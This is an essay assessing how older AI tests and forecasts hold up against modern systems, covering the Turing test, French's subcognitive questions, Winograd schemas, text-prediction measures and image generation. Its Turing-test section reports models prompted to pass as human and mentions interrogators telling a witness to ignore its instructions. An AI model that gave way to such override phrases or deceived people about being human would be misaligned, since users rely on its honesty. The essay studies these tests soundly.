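Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, as a tested system, a product on sale or an experiment in the field. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and left out statements too vague to judge.

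Ten of the 1997 speech survey's twelve medians are dates, which can be scored under either rule. Under Fye's rule, statement 12 passes, because its window runs from 2013 to the end of 2026. Statements 10 and 11 have the same window and might pass on a generous reading. Statement 6 fails, because its window doesn't open until 2034. That makes one success in ten, or three at best, which is about in line with Fye's 14%. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, most of the failures would count as successes, because shops already sold dictation software in 1997 and some telephone menus and cars accepted spoken commands by the dates given. The speech researchers were therefore about average as forecasters, predicting fairly well what would exist but poorly when people would use it.

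Kott and Perconti acknowledge a serious gap in their method. They counted predicted technologies that engineers failed to deliver, but not technologies that arrived and that nobody had predicted. The 1997 form has the same gap. None of its statements covers a machine that writes an essay or a computer program on request, so nobody knows whether the people in Santa Barbara would have answered 2020, 2100 or never.

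## Applying the period's own tests to language models

Some researchers had already written down what a machine would have to do with language to count as intelligent. Their tests make up for some of what the forecasts lack, because anyone can compare the tests with what GPT-3 and its successors have done.

The pass mark of a test from 1990 was fixed before anyone knew how the language models of the 2020s would score, so their results can't have influenced it. Medical researchers register their hypotheses before collecting data for much the same reason.

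A test that was put in writing can still be a bad test of intelligence, as chess turned out to be. Researchers who proposed a test usually gave a reason for thinking that only an intelligent machine could pass it, and that reason has to be judged separately from the score.

Some of these tests are older or newer than the 1980s and 1990s. Alan Turing's and Claude Shannon's are from around 1950, but researchers were still arguing about them forty years later. The Winograd Schema Challenge is from 2010, so it reflects what people who had worked in AI since the 1980s believed after two more decades of experience.

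### Turing's game and its judges

Turing, a British mathematician, described his game in 1950. An interrogator types questions to two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to pass for the human. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. This means the machine has to win at least 30% of its games. Later writers often prefer a threshold of 50%, where interrogators do no better than chance.

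Turing thought the game demanded intelligence because the interrogator could bring up almost any subject. His sample questions included a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. A machine that relied on prepared answers would soon run out of them.

The Loebner contests, which began in Boston in November 1991, were a public version of the game. The organisers made it easier by limiting each program to one topic. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, described the first contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so almost any odd reply was acceptable. Three judges took a human Shakespeare enthusiast for a computer, at least one of them because of how much she knew about Shakespeare.

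Researchers had good reason to distrust lay judges thirty years before GPT-3. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) call the Loebner contest a competition of dubious worth. They are equally dismissive of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges at a London event in 2014. That met Turing's 30% mark, but hardly anyone in AI thought the program was intelligent. Someone who is unimpressed when a language model passes today is therefore not necessarily changing their standard after the fact.

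Controlled Turing test results for GPT-3 itself are hard to find. In July 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker questioned it informally. It answered ordinary trivia well, but it also told him that his foot had two eyes and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Either answer would have immediately shown an interrogator that it was the machine.

The nearest controlled figure is for GPT-3.5, a slightly later model from GPT-3's family. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a simpler game in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. People judged GPT-3.5 to be human in 20% of games. They judged ELIZA to be human in 22%, although it is a 1960s program that follows simple hand-written rules and researchers in 1980 already regarded it as a trick. The best version of GPT-4 reached 49.7%, compared with 66% for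 real people.

### The 2025 experiment

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with two witnesses at once, as Turing described it. They recruited 126 undergraduates at their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants took turns as interrogator and as human witness. The interrogator talked to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,023 games. They added a longer experiment to the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

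They tested ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The basic prompt told a model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and included recent news and details of the experiment. A longer "persona" prompt told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

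| Machine witness | Interrogators chose the machine | Interrogators chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass by Turing's 70% figure even without the persona, but only if the two groups are pooled. The undergraduates identified the human correctly 72% of the time against GPT-4.5 without a persona and 74% of the time against LLaMa, so both models narrowly failed with them. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on campus knowledge and shared slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5 fooled the students too, in 69% of games.

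Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of 150 games, and chose ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped interrogators spot ELIZA, but they still did worse than chance against GPT-5.

The persona prompt is the most awkward part of the result. It doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and the researchers had picked it because it did best among five prompts in an earlier trial. Goostman's makers similarly presented their program as a 13-year-old writing in a second language, whom nobody would expect to know much. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that superficial tricks can't explain a win over a real person who is also trying to look human. This is a fair defence of the pass, but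 it does less to show that the models understood the task. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human would take. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and might have done better if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that none of the experiments it reviews followed Turing's original instructions, and that online experimenters can't control where the human players are or what is happening around them. The first objection is weak because Turing's instructions are vague enough to support several versions of the game. The lack of expert interrogators matters more. Jones and Bergen found no link between participants' accuracy and their knowledge of language models, but they didn't recruit specialists, pay for correct answers or let people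 practise with feedback.

The interrogators also asked easier questions than Turing had expected. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned linguistic style, such as typing errors. One of the more reliable signs of a real person was *not* knowing something, so knowing a lot could count against a person, as it did for the Shakespeare enthusiast. Passing this version of the test shows that a machine can imitate a stranger in a short chat, which is much less than Turing thought a pass would require.

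### French's odd questions

Robert French, who had worked with Hofstadter, thought that the right questions would expose any machine that hadn't lived a human life. He presented the idea in *Subcognitive Probing* (1988) and developed it in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). In the later paper, he agrees with Turing that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but thinks the test is so demanding that it only detects *human* intelligence. He compares it with a test for flight devised by islanders who have only seen seagulls fly. To pass, a flyer's radar track must look exactly like a seagull's, so helicopters and bats both fail.

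Before the test, French's interrogator asks a sample of people to rate strange combinations of words from 0 to 10 and averages the ratings for each. She then asks the two witnesses the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the averages. One question is how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as a name for a Kellogg's breakfast cereal. French says most people would find it terrible, because "flug" faintly suggests "ugly" and "thug", and "blogs", which didn't yet have its present meaning, suggests "blob" and "bog". Another is to rate dry leaves as hiding places. Anyone who has seen children jump into a pile of leaves can make the connection, though it isn't in any dictionary, and French suggests a rating of about 4.

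He calls such questions subcognitive, meaning their answers come from associations below the level of conscious thought. He argues that only experience of the world could supply these associations. A programmer couldn't type them all in, because they are too many and too faint, and a questioner can always invent new nonsense words.

Peter Turney, a Canadian computer scientist, thought that text might supply them instead. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used the AltaVista search engine, which indexed about 350 million web pages. To rate coconut shells as musical instruments, he counted the pages where the two phrases appeared within ten words of each other and divided by the number of pages that mentioned coconut shells:

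$$\frac{\text{hits(musical instruments NEAR coconut shells)}}{\text{hits(coconut shells)}} = \frac{5}{1{,}880} \approx 0.0027$$

Radios came to about 0.0012 and banana peels to 0.0003. Turney rescaled these values to run from 1 to 10, which gave coconut shells 10, radios 4 and banana peels 1. The people he informally asked agreed with the order. He also rated "Flugly", another of French's invented names, as 10 for a teddy bear, 2 for an accountant in a film and 1 for a glamorous actress.

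Those numbers were based on little evidence. AltaVista couldn't find pages containing a made-up word, so Turney searched for words beginning with "Flu". The actress's score came from a single page, about a milk advertisement by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board.

In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) then tried the method on new questions. It rated lawyers as slimeballs at 1.06, slightly below lawyers as kangaroos, whereas 26 undergraduates put slimeballs near the top. It also rated John the best of twenty names for both a father and a mother, because "father" and "mother" tend to appear in the same passages. Counting neighbouring words could show that words were related, but not how. French and Labiouse doubted that methods of this kind would ever succeed, and said that to change their minds,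 an interrogator would have to run out of questions that gave the machine away.

GPT-3 is a much better test of Turney's general idea than his own program was. It too learned from text alone, but its predictions depend on the order and context of the words, so it can easily distinguish a father's name from a mother's. The obvious experiment is to compare GPT-3 directly with a polled sample on French's list, but nobody seems to have published one. In a similar study in 2023, Raja Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches and tastes were. The models' ratings correlated with people's for all six kinds of sensation tested, which is hard to reconcile with French's view that such associations require a body.

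The conversation experiment also gives some indirect evidence. LLaMa-3.1-405B handles only text, and with the persona it did about as well as real people. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, and Jones and Bergen note that the training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick like telling the witness to ignore its instructions. French was perhaps right that strange input is a good probe, though here it may have worked by prompting an unusual reply. Few interrogators tried it, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

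French's scoring rule also has a flaw that a language model could exploit. Let $m_i$ be the average human rating on question $i$ and $r_i$ a witness's rating. The interrogator could measure the distance over $n$ questions as

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - m_i)^2$$

If individuals typically differ from the average by 2 points (an invented figure), a person's squared distance from it will be about 4. A machine that is always 1.5 points off scores 2.25, so an interrogator following the rule would pick the machine as the human. Language models are good at predicting a typical answer because they learn from the writing of millions of people. The interrogator could correct for this by looking for a realistic amount of eccentricity, but French's version favors whichever candidate is closer to the average.

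None of this completely refutes French. His interrogator is an expert who has removed from her questionnaire everything the machine can handle. In his 2000 follow-up, *Peeking behind the screen*, he says the standard test is too hard for any machine that isn't a "carbon copy" of a person. A determined specialist could probably still identify current chatbots, if only by their style. But that would support a weaker claim than the one French made in 1990, when he expected ordinary-looking questions about leaves and cereal to be enough. GPT-3's worst answers in 2020 were to absurd questions about the eyes on a foot, which don't take a lifetime of subtle associations to answer.

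### The trophy and the suitcase

Terry Winograd's doctoral work, published in 1972, contains a sentence that AI researchers quoted for decades: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about councils, protests and reasons for refusing permits to work out who "they" are.

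Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, turned this into a test in 2010, and Davis wrote most of the sentences that summer, at a rate of about three an hour. The standard example is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *large*.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*.

The program must decide what "it" refers to. The trophy is meant to go inside the suitcase, and an object doesn't fit if it is too large or its container is too small. So "it" is the trophy when the sentence says "large" and the suitcase when it says "small". The program gets one sentence from the pair, chosen at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, gives the same answer to both sentences and so is right half the time.

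The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by counting which words appear together. They rejected a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "fast" often appears near "racing car". People get about 95% right. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the designers regarded any score reliably above 50% as significant, but wanted one close to 100% before anyone claimed human-level ability at the task. They also expected a program that could reason about suitcases, permits and college fees to know a great deal more, and to have some means of learning the rest.

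The scores rose quickly after a slow start. At the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the main collection, 57.1%, to 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5% with a language model further trained on pronoun problems. Davis gives the figure as 75%, probably because the same system scored 74.7% on a reworded version of the test. By November 2019 another group had reached 90.1%.

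GPT-3 got between 88% and 90% without any extra training on pronouns. OpenAI's researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compared the probability of the rest of the sentence. For the trophy example, the program answers correctly if

$$P(\text{is too large} \mid \ldots \text{because the trophy}) > P(\text{is too large} \mid \ldots \text{because the suitcase})$$

For this to work, the model only needs to assign a higher probability to one continuation than to the other, so nobody has to write down a fact about containers.

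Part of the success came from flaws in the test. OpenAI found 132 of the Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format. On the sentences with no such overlap the score was only 2.6 percentage points lower, so simple leakage doesn't explain much. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 standard sentences contained giveaway associations. In one, a tree falls through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. A program that solved all 37 this way and guessed the rest would score

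$$\frac{37 + 236/2}{273} \approx 57\%$$

That is almost exactly the 2018 score but far below 90%, so the later systems must have used more than these obvious cues.

The most damaging criticism concerns the scoring. Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that lenient evaluation, leftover cues and leaked knowledge had all inflated the results. They gave a model credit only when it got both sentences of a pair right. By this measure, a model that gets 90% of the individual sentences right could score as low as 80%, and one that always picks the same noun drops from 50% to zero. The models they examined did much worse under stricter conditions like this. Those models were smaller than GPT-3, and the finding may not hold for later ones.

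WinoGrande, a harder collection, is a better measure of progress since then. Its makers gathered about 44,000 problems from online workers and removed many that contained statistical clues to the answer, although Kocijan and colleagues object that the problems often break Levesque's rules. GPT-3 scored 77.7% with some examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. People score about 94%. Developers of the systems of 2025 and 2026 seldom report results on either test.

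Davis and his co-authors have accepted that the challenge failed as a measure of common sense. Hofstadter had warned Davis in an email of February 2011 that he expected "very smart engineering types" to find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without touching the larger problem of understanding. He was right that a program could succeed without the general ability the designers hoped for. But the method that succeeded also worked on other tasks. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write news stories, though its developers hadn't built it for any of those tasks in particular. Neither side in 2011 seems to have considered a system that was both so broad and so unreliable.

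### Guessing the next letter

Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a passage one character at a time, trying again until they got each one right. In one trial in his 1951 paper, the reader got 79 of 102 characters on the first attempt. People can do this because they know spelling, grammar, stock phrases and what a writer is likely to mean.

Good guessing means that the text contains little new information per letter. For a program, the measure is cross-entropy. If $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ are the characters of a text and $Q$ is the probability that the program gives each one, having seen those before it, then

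$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 Q(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

in bits per character. A program that always gives the right character a probability of one half scores 1 bit. One that treats 26 letters and a space as equally likely scores $\log_2 27$, or about 4.75. Lower is better.

Shannon estimated from his readers' guesses that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King got about 1.3 by having people bet on the next letter, which forced the bettors to show how confident they were. The best machine figure of the early 1990s came from Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM, whose model scored 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus in 1992, capitals and punctuation included. The model was a version of IBM's word-counting language model and had learned from 583 million words. Brown and his colleagues challenged others to beat this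 score but did not claim that beating it would require intelligence.

Matthew Mahoney did make that claim. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), he argued that predicting text perfectly is at least as hard as Turing's game. (Prediction and compression are the same problem, because a program that predicts a text at $H$ bits per character can store it in about that much space.) Suppose a machine knows the probability of any stretch of human dialogue. Then for a question $Q$ it can find the probability of every possible answer $A$:

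$$P(A \mid Q) = \frac{P(QA)}{P(Q)}$$

If a program picks answers with the same probabilities as people do, no interrogator can tell it from a person. Compression would therefore give researchers a version of Turing's test that gives a numerical score and needs no judges.

GPT-3 answers questions in much the same way. Few documents from the 1990s describe the approach behind modern chatbots so directly, though Mahoney was proposing a test and didn't forecast when anyone would pass it.

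GPT-3's score needs converting. Its developers reported a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20.5 equally likely words. English words take up about 5.5 characters, counting the space, so

$$\frac{\log_2 20.5}{5.5} \approx \frac{4.36}{5.5} \approx 0.79 \text{ bits per character.}$$

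Another group measured 0.72 bits per byte for GPT-3 on a large mixture of web pages, books and computer code. In English, a byte is nearly always one character.

Both figures are less than half of IBM's 1.75 and well below the 1.3 of Cover and King's gamblers. The texts and alphabets differ, and people aren't used to putting a probability on every letter, so a gap of a few tenths is only weak evidence that models predict better than people. But in 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the two directly by having people and language models predict the next fragment of the same web texts. The people did worse than even a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3.

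Machines have continued to improve. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, could compress a billion characters of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, or 0.66 bits per character. This figure excludes the model's own size, and Chinchilla may have seen the articles in training. The developers of the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 seldom publish a comparable figure.

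GPT-3 met the human standard in 2020, the same year it said that a foot has two eyes. But Mahoney's proof requires the exact probabilities of human dialogue, and a good average score doesn't guarantee them. Choosing at random between the trophy and the suitcase adds 1 bit to a program's total, or only 0.0005 bits per character on a page of 2,000 characters. If the same program beats people by 0.5 bits per character on spelling and common phrases, it is 1,000 bits ahead on that page, so it could misunderstand every important sentence and still score much better.

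Programs that can't converse have since passed the same mark. The Hutter Prize, which grew out of Mahoney's idea, rewards compression of a billion characters of Wikipedia and includes the program's size in the result. The 2024 record was about 111 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per character. Wikipedia's formatting codes make it easier to predict than plain prose, so the comparison with Shannon's readers is inexact, but the record does show that a low score is little evidence of an ability to converse.

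### The results together

For Turing's game and French's questions, the table gives the closest available evidence where nobody has published a result for GPT-3 itself.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-3 | Current systems | Did passing show what the author expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game (1950) | Interrogators right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | No controlled result; people took GPT-3.5 for human in 20% of one-witness games | Interrogators right 41% of the time against GPT-5 with a persona, after 15 minutes | Partly. It showed convincing imitation in short chats, but few interrogators tested reasoning |
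| French's rating questions (1990) | Ratings at least as close to the human average as a real person's | No published run of his list; GPT models' judgements of colours and sounds correlate with people's | Untested with a prepared expert; questions about human experience rarely expose them | Not settled. Text conveys far more human association than French allowed |
| Winograd Schema Challenge (2010) | Close to 100%; people score about 95% | 88–90% | Above 90% since 2019; developers seldom report it now | No. Its own designers say that it doesn't measure common sense |
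| Text prediction (Mahoney, 1999) | Human performance, about 1.3 bits per character | About 0.8 | About 0.7 or lower | No. A good average score doesn't ensure sensible answers, though prediction did prove to be a way to build a chatbot |

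## Applying the period's own tests to vision and image generation

Vision researchers of the 1980s described what a seeing machine would have to do, and by then most of them thought it would be very hard. But they had no test like Turing's game, with a pass mark that anyone could check forty years later.

### Marr's three stages

David Marr, who had moved from brain research to the AI laboratory at MIT, gave the most influential account in *Vision*, published in 1982, after his death. Marr defined seeing as finding out from images what is in the world and where it is. A machine would do this in three stages. First it would find edges and other local changes in brightness. From these it would work out how far away each visible patch of surface is and which way it slopes. Finally it would describe each object as a solid shape, independent of viewpoint, so that a cup would have the same description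 from above as from the side. It could then recognise the cup by comparing this description with stored ones.

Marr recalls in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the book's first chapter, that in the 1960s almost nobody realised machine vision was difficult, because people see so easily. In 1966, for example, Seymour Papert of MIT proposed that a group of students build a significant part of a visual system in one summer, with naming objects as the final goal. Even finding edges proved hard, because an edge that matters to an object's shape may produce no change in brightness, while texture and lighting produce many changes where there is no edge.

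Some researchers therefore restricted themselves to scenes of matte white toy blocks on a black background, where they did well. In 1975 David Waltz, who later made one of the period's few forecasts of human-level AI, more or less solved the problem of reading a line drawing of such blocks as solid objects. Researchers hoped to extend these methods to ordinary scenes, but Marr reports that they couldn't. Marr gave no timetable for his own programme, and DARPA's 1983 milestones are unusual in setting target years for vision.

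According to an article in The New York Review of Books, another obstacle was that a seeing robot would need an enormous memory full of pictures of whatever it might encounter, such as grandmothers, teddy bears and bugs. This was a reasonable worry before the web, and engineers eventually succeeded by collecting the pictures.

### Moravec's one-year-old

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that programs could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill in perceiving and moving about. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, making these abilities very efficient and seemingly effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and people aren't especially good at it. Other researchers made similar observations, but the idea is named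 after him.

Moravec's observation ranks abilities by difficulty but gives no dates. As a forecast of which abilities would come first, it did well in the 1990s, when Deep Blue won at chess and no program could name the things in an ordinary photograph. It did less well later, since programs matched people on a standard test of naming objects in photographs in 2015, five years before GPT-3 wrote passable news stories. A defender of Moravec could fairly reply that naming the objects in a photograph is a small part of what a one-year-old does.

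### From ten digits to a thousand kinds of object

Neural networks had their best early success in vision with handwritten digits. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs published results from a network trained on 7,291 digits from envelopes handled by the Buffalo, New York, post office. It misclassified about 5% of 2,007 new digits. When the researchers excluded the 12% of digits with the least certain classifications, the error rate on the rest fell to 1%. The network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters.

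There are only ten digits to recognize, and the researchers had already isolated each one and scaled it to a standard size. In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman estimated that people can tell apart roughly 30,000 kinds of object, in any position and against any background. Apart from DARPA's plan, no 1980s forecast seems to survive that gives a date for when a machine would do this.

Researchers eventually settled on the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, as their test. A program learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses about each new photograph. It failed if none of the five was right. The best entry failed on 28% of photographs in 2010 and on 15% in 2012, when a much larger network of the same kind as LeCun's won. In February 2015 researchers at Microsoft reported a failure rate of 4.9%, just below a human rate of 5.1%.

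That human figure comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who practised on 500 photographs before labelling 1,500. A second volunteer failed on 12% of a smaller sample. The categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog, which favours a program trained on a million labelled photographs. Programs were also less accurate on less typical scenes. In 2019 researchers at MIT published ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its back. The accuracy of leading programs dropped by roughly 40 to 45 percentage points on these photographs.

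The 2015 result is only a partial success by Marr's standard, because the networks identified what was in an image but not where it was. They did so without first computing any of the representations of solid shape that researchers had proposed. This fits Davis's remark that the method surprised him more than the accomplishments did, since leading vision researchers had thought such intermediate stages were necessary.

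### Pictures from a sentence

Researchers had stated the goal of recognising objects, but far fewer thought about the reverse task of turning a sentence into a picture. Those who did worked on a small version of it.

Terry Winograd's language program of about 1970 displayed a simulated table of blocks and rearranged them when a user typed a request. In 1975 Robert Simmons of the University of Texas described a program that drew scenes with a clown, a pole and a boat from short English sentences. *Natural Language Driven Image Generation*, a 1984 paper by Giovanni Adorni, Mauro Di Manzo and Fausto Giunchiglia, described a system that took simple phrases placing one object in relation to another and worked out a scene, using hand-written rules about support and balance. WordsEye, which Bob Coyne and Richard Sproat presented in 2001, did the same on a larger scale with a library of ready-made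 three-dimensional models.

These programs could depict only what their programmers had supplied, but they handled "on" and "under" correctly because the programmers had defined those words. DALL-E 2 can depict far more, but it handles such spatial relations less reliably.

The best-known art program of the period was AARON, which the British painter Harold Cohen worked on from the early 1970s until his death in 2016. Cohen wrote rules for drawing closed shapes, and later for plants and human figures, including how limbs join a body and overlap. AARON's drawings hung in major museums. The program didn't accept sentences as input and could draw only what Cohen's rules covered, so a user couldn't ask it for a teddy bear on a skateboard.

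Kurzweil came closest to a dated forecast about machine art in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He expected that by 2009 most visual art would come from people collaborating with intelligent art software, and that by 2019 people would take machine artists seriously. The first forecast failed, unless ordinary photo-editing software counts as intelligent. Whether the second came true is a matter of taste. Christie's sold a portrait made with a neural network for $432,500 in October 2018, but the novelty probably accounted for much of the price. Neither forecast included software that makes a picture from a typed caption.

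Hofstadter stated a criterion in a 1982 essay on typefaces, where he argued that a program able to handle the shapes of letters as flexibly as people do would need full general intelligence. In the following years, he and his students turned this into a task in their Letter Spirit project. Given a few lower-case letters in some style, the program had to design the rest of the alphabet to match. To keep the problem manageable, they restricted each letter to a selection from 56 short line segments on a grid.

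In 2018 Samaneh Azadi and colleagues published a network that completes an alphabet of capitals from a few ornamental examples. It had learned from about 10,000 typefaces and could do nothing else. If completing an alphabet is the test, Hofstadter was wrong about what passing it requires. He could answer that the network only imitates, whereas Letter Spirit was meant to judge and revise its own designs. He could also answer that real flexibility includes inventing a style unlike any of the 10,000. That is a fair reading of his essay, but it makes the test much harder to apply.

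There seems to be no surviving dated forecast from the 1980s or 1990s of a program that would turn any sentence into a realistic picture, so there is no prediction to score. Without such forecasts, it is also hard to interpret Davis's list of things that surprised him, which includes no image program. He may have half expected one, or he may never have considered the question and so had no expectation for DALL-E 2 to contradict.

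### How DALL-E 2 gets from words to pixels

DALL-E 2's mistakes are easier to understand after a closer look at CLIP's lists of numbers, which link the caption to the picture.

1. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures with captions. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers $u$ and another that turns a caption into a list $v$ of the same length. Take $N$ pictures with their captions. Training adjusts both networks to raise, for each picture $k$, the share

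$$\frac{\exp(u_k \cdot v_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_k \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where $u \cdot v$ measures how well the two lists agree and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The share is close to 1 if the picture agrees with its own caption much better than with the other $N-1$. Training does the same for each caption against all the pictures.

2. For a new caption, a second network produces a picture-list $u$ to go with it. It starts with random numbers and cleans them up step by step. The engineers trained it by adding noise to the lists of real pictures and penalising the squared difference between its guess and the clean list. DALL-E 2 does this twice and keeps the list that agrees better with $v$.

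3. A third network turns noise into a small picture, guided by $u$ and by the caption. During training, the engineers blanked out $u$ 10% of the time and the caption 50% of the time, so the network also learned to work without them. At each step it makes a prediction with the guidance and one without, and the system exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{prediction} = \text{without} + s\,(\text{with} - \text{without}), \quad s > 1$$

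4. The two networks that enlarge the picture don't use the caption, because Ramesh and colleagues found that it didn't help.

The formula in step 1 may explain why the program mixed up the colours of two cubes. CLIP can nearly always pick the right caption out of thousands by detecting that the picture contains cubes, something red and something blue. Hardly any of the other captions describe the same cubes with the colours swapped, so training does little to make CLIP record which cube is which colour. The third network also receives the caption, which the engineers had hoped would supply the missing information, but they found that it helped little.

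GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI program that didn't use CLIP's lists in this way, did better on the cubes. When Ramesh and colleagues asked people to compare the two programs' pictures, DALL-E 2 won 45% of the time on how well the picture matched the caption and 70% on variety. So the confusion over colours was partly a side effect of a design that OpenAI chose for other reasons, and was weak evidence about what trained networks could do. DALL-E 2 probably garbled lettering because it receives its caption as word fragments, which hide the spelling.

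### Basketballs, iguanas and spoons

This table gives some of the results that Marcus and colleagues got with their hard captions in the spring of 2022, in shortened form.

| Caption | Correct images out of ten | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Couple in evening wear in a downpour, no umbrellas | 6 | Umbrellas in two images |
| Flowered red basketball in front of a similar blue one | 1 | Most left out part of the description |
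| Elephant behind a tree, trunk on one side and back legs on the other | 1 | Elephant in front of the tree or in the wrong position |
| Man in the shadow of a maple on a January afternoon in New England | 0 | Man not in the shadow |
| Old man talking to his parents | 0 | Nobody older than the man |
| Paying for a tiny pizza with a pizza-sized quarter | 0 | No giant coin |

The program drew the maple trees without leaves, although the caption doesn't mention leaves. The testers had expected it to miss this detail. They also called the visual quality stunning and noted that the right measure of success depends on the use. A graphic artist needs only one good picture out of ten, while a system that people trust with their safety has to be right nearly every time.

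In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran an experiment that summer in which 169 participants, rather than the testers themselves, judged the images. They tested 15 basic relations, eight physical (such as "in", "under" and "tied to") and seven involving an agent (such as "pushing" and "helping"). For each relation they drew five random pairs from a list of 12 objects and characters, including a teacup, a robot and an iguana. They collected 18 images for each of the 75 captions and asked the participants to select the ones that matched.

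On average, raters accepted 22% of the images. The figure was 28% for relations with an agent and 17% for physical ones, and no relation scored reliably above 50%. Results varied widely between captions, with raters accepting 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman report that DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. They conclude that its successes came from having many similar pictures in its training data, and that it had not learned the general meaning of "in" or "on". The spoon and cup example supports this conclusion well. But they didn't ask people to draw the same captions, so we don't know how many quick human sketches the raters would have accepted.

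Neither test chose typical captions. Tang and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making*, wrote spatial captions without trying to trip the program up. Each caption produced at least one correct image, though most images were wrong. These results are compatible with the other two. If each image has a 22% chance of being right, and the images are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

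$$1 - (1 - 0.22)^{10} \approx 92\%.$$

DALL-E 2 would appear to handle relations almost perfectly if judged by the best of ten images, but very poorly if judged by one chosen at random.

*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reports that DALL-E 2 broke the rule that a word refers to one thing at a time. Asked for a bat flying over a baseball stadium, it tended to draw both the animal and a wooden bat. The researchers picked examples that showed the fault clearly, so their results don't measure how often it occurred in ordinary use.

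### Alexander's bet

Alexander wrote in June 2022 that he expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research", and that a slightly better language model would probably solve most of them. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence. They bet $100 on it, so both forecasts have a date and a stated criterion.

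*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a July 2025 post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the terms of the bet. It used five captions, each combining a style, a place and an awkward detail, such as a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms or a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a program could depict at least three captions correctly in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

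| Date | Program | Captions right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3, or 1 | Alexander, or Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
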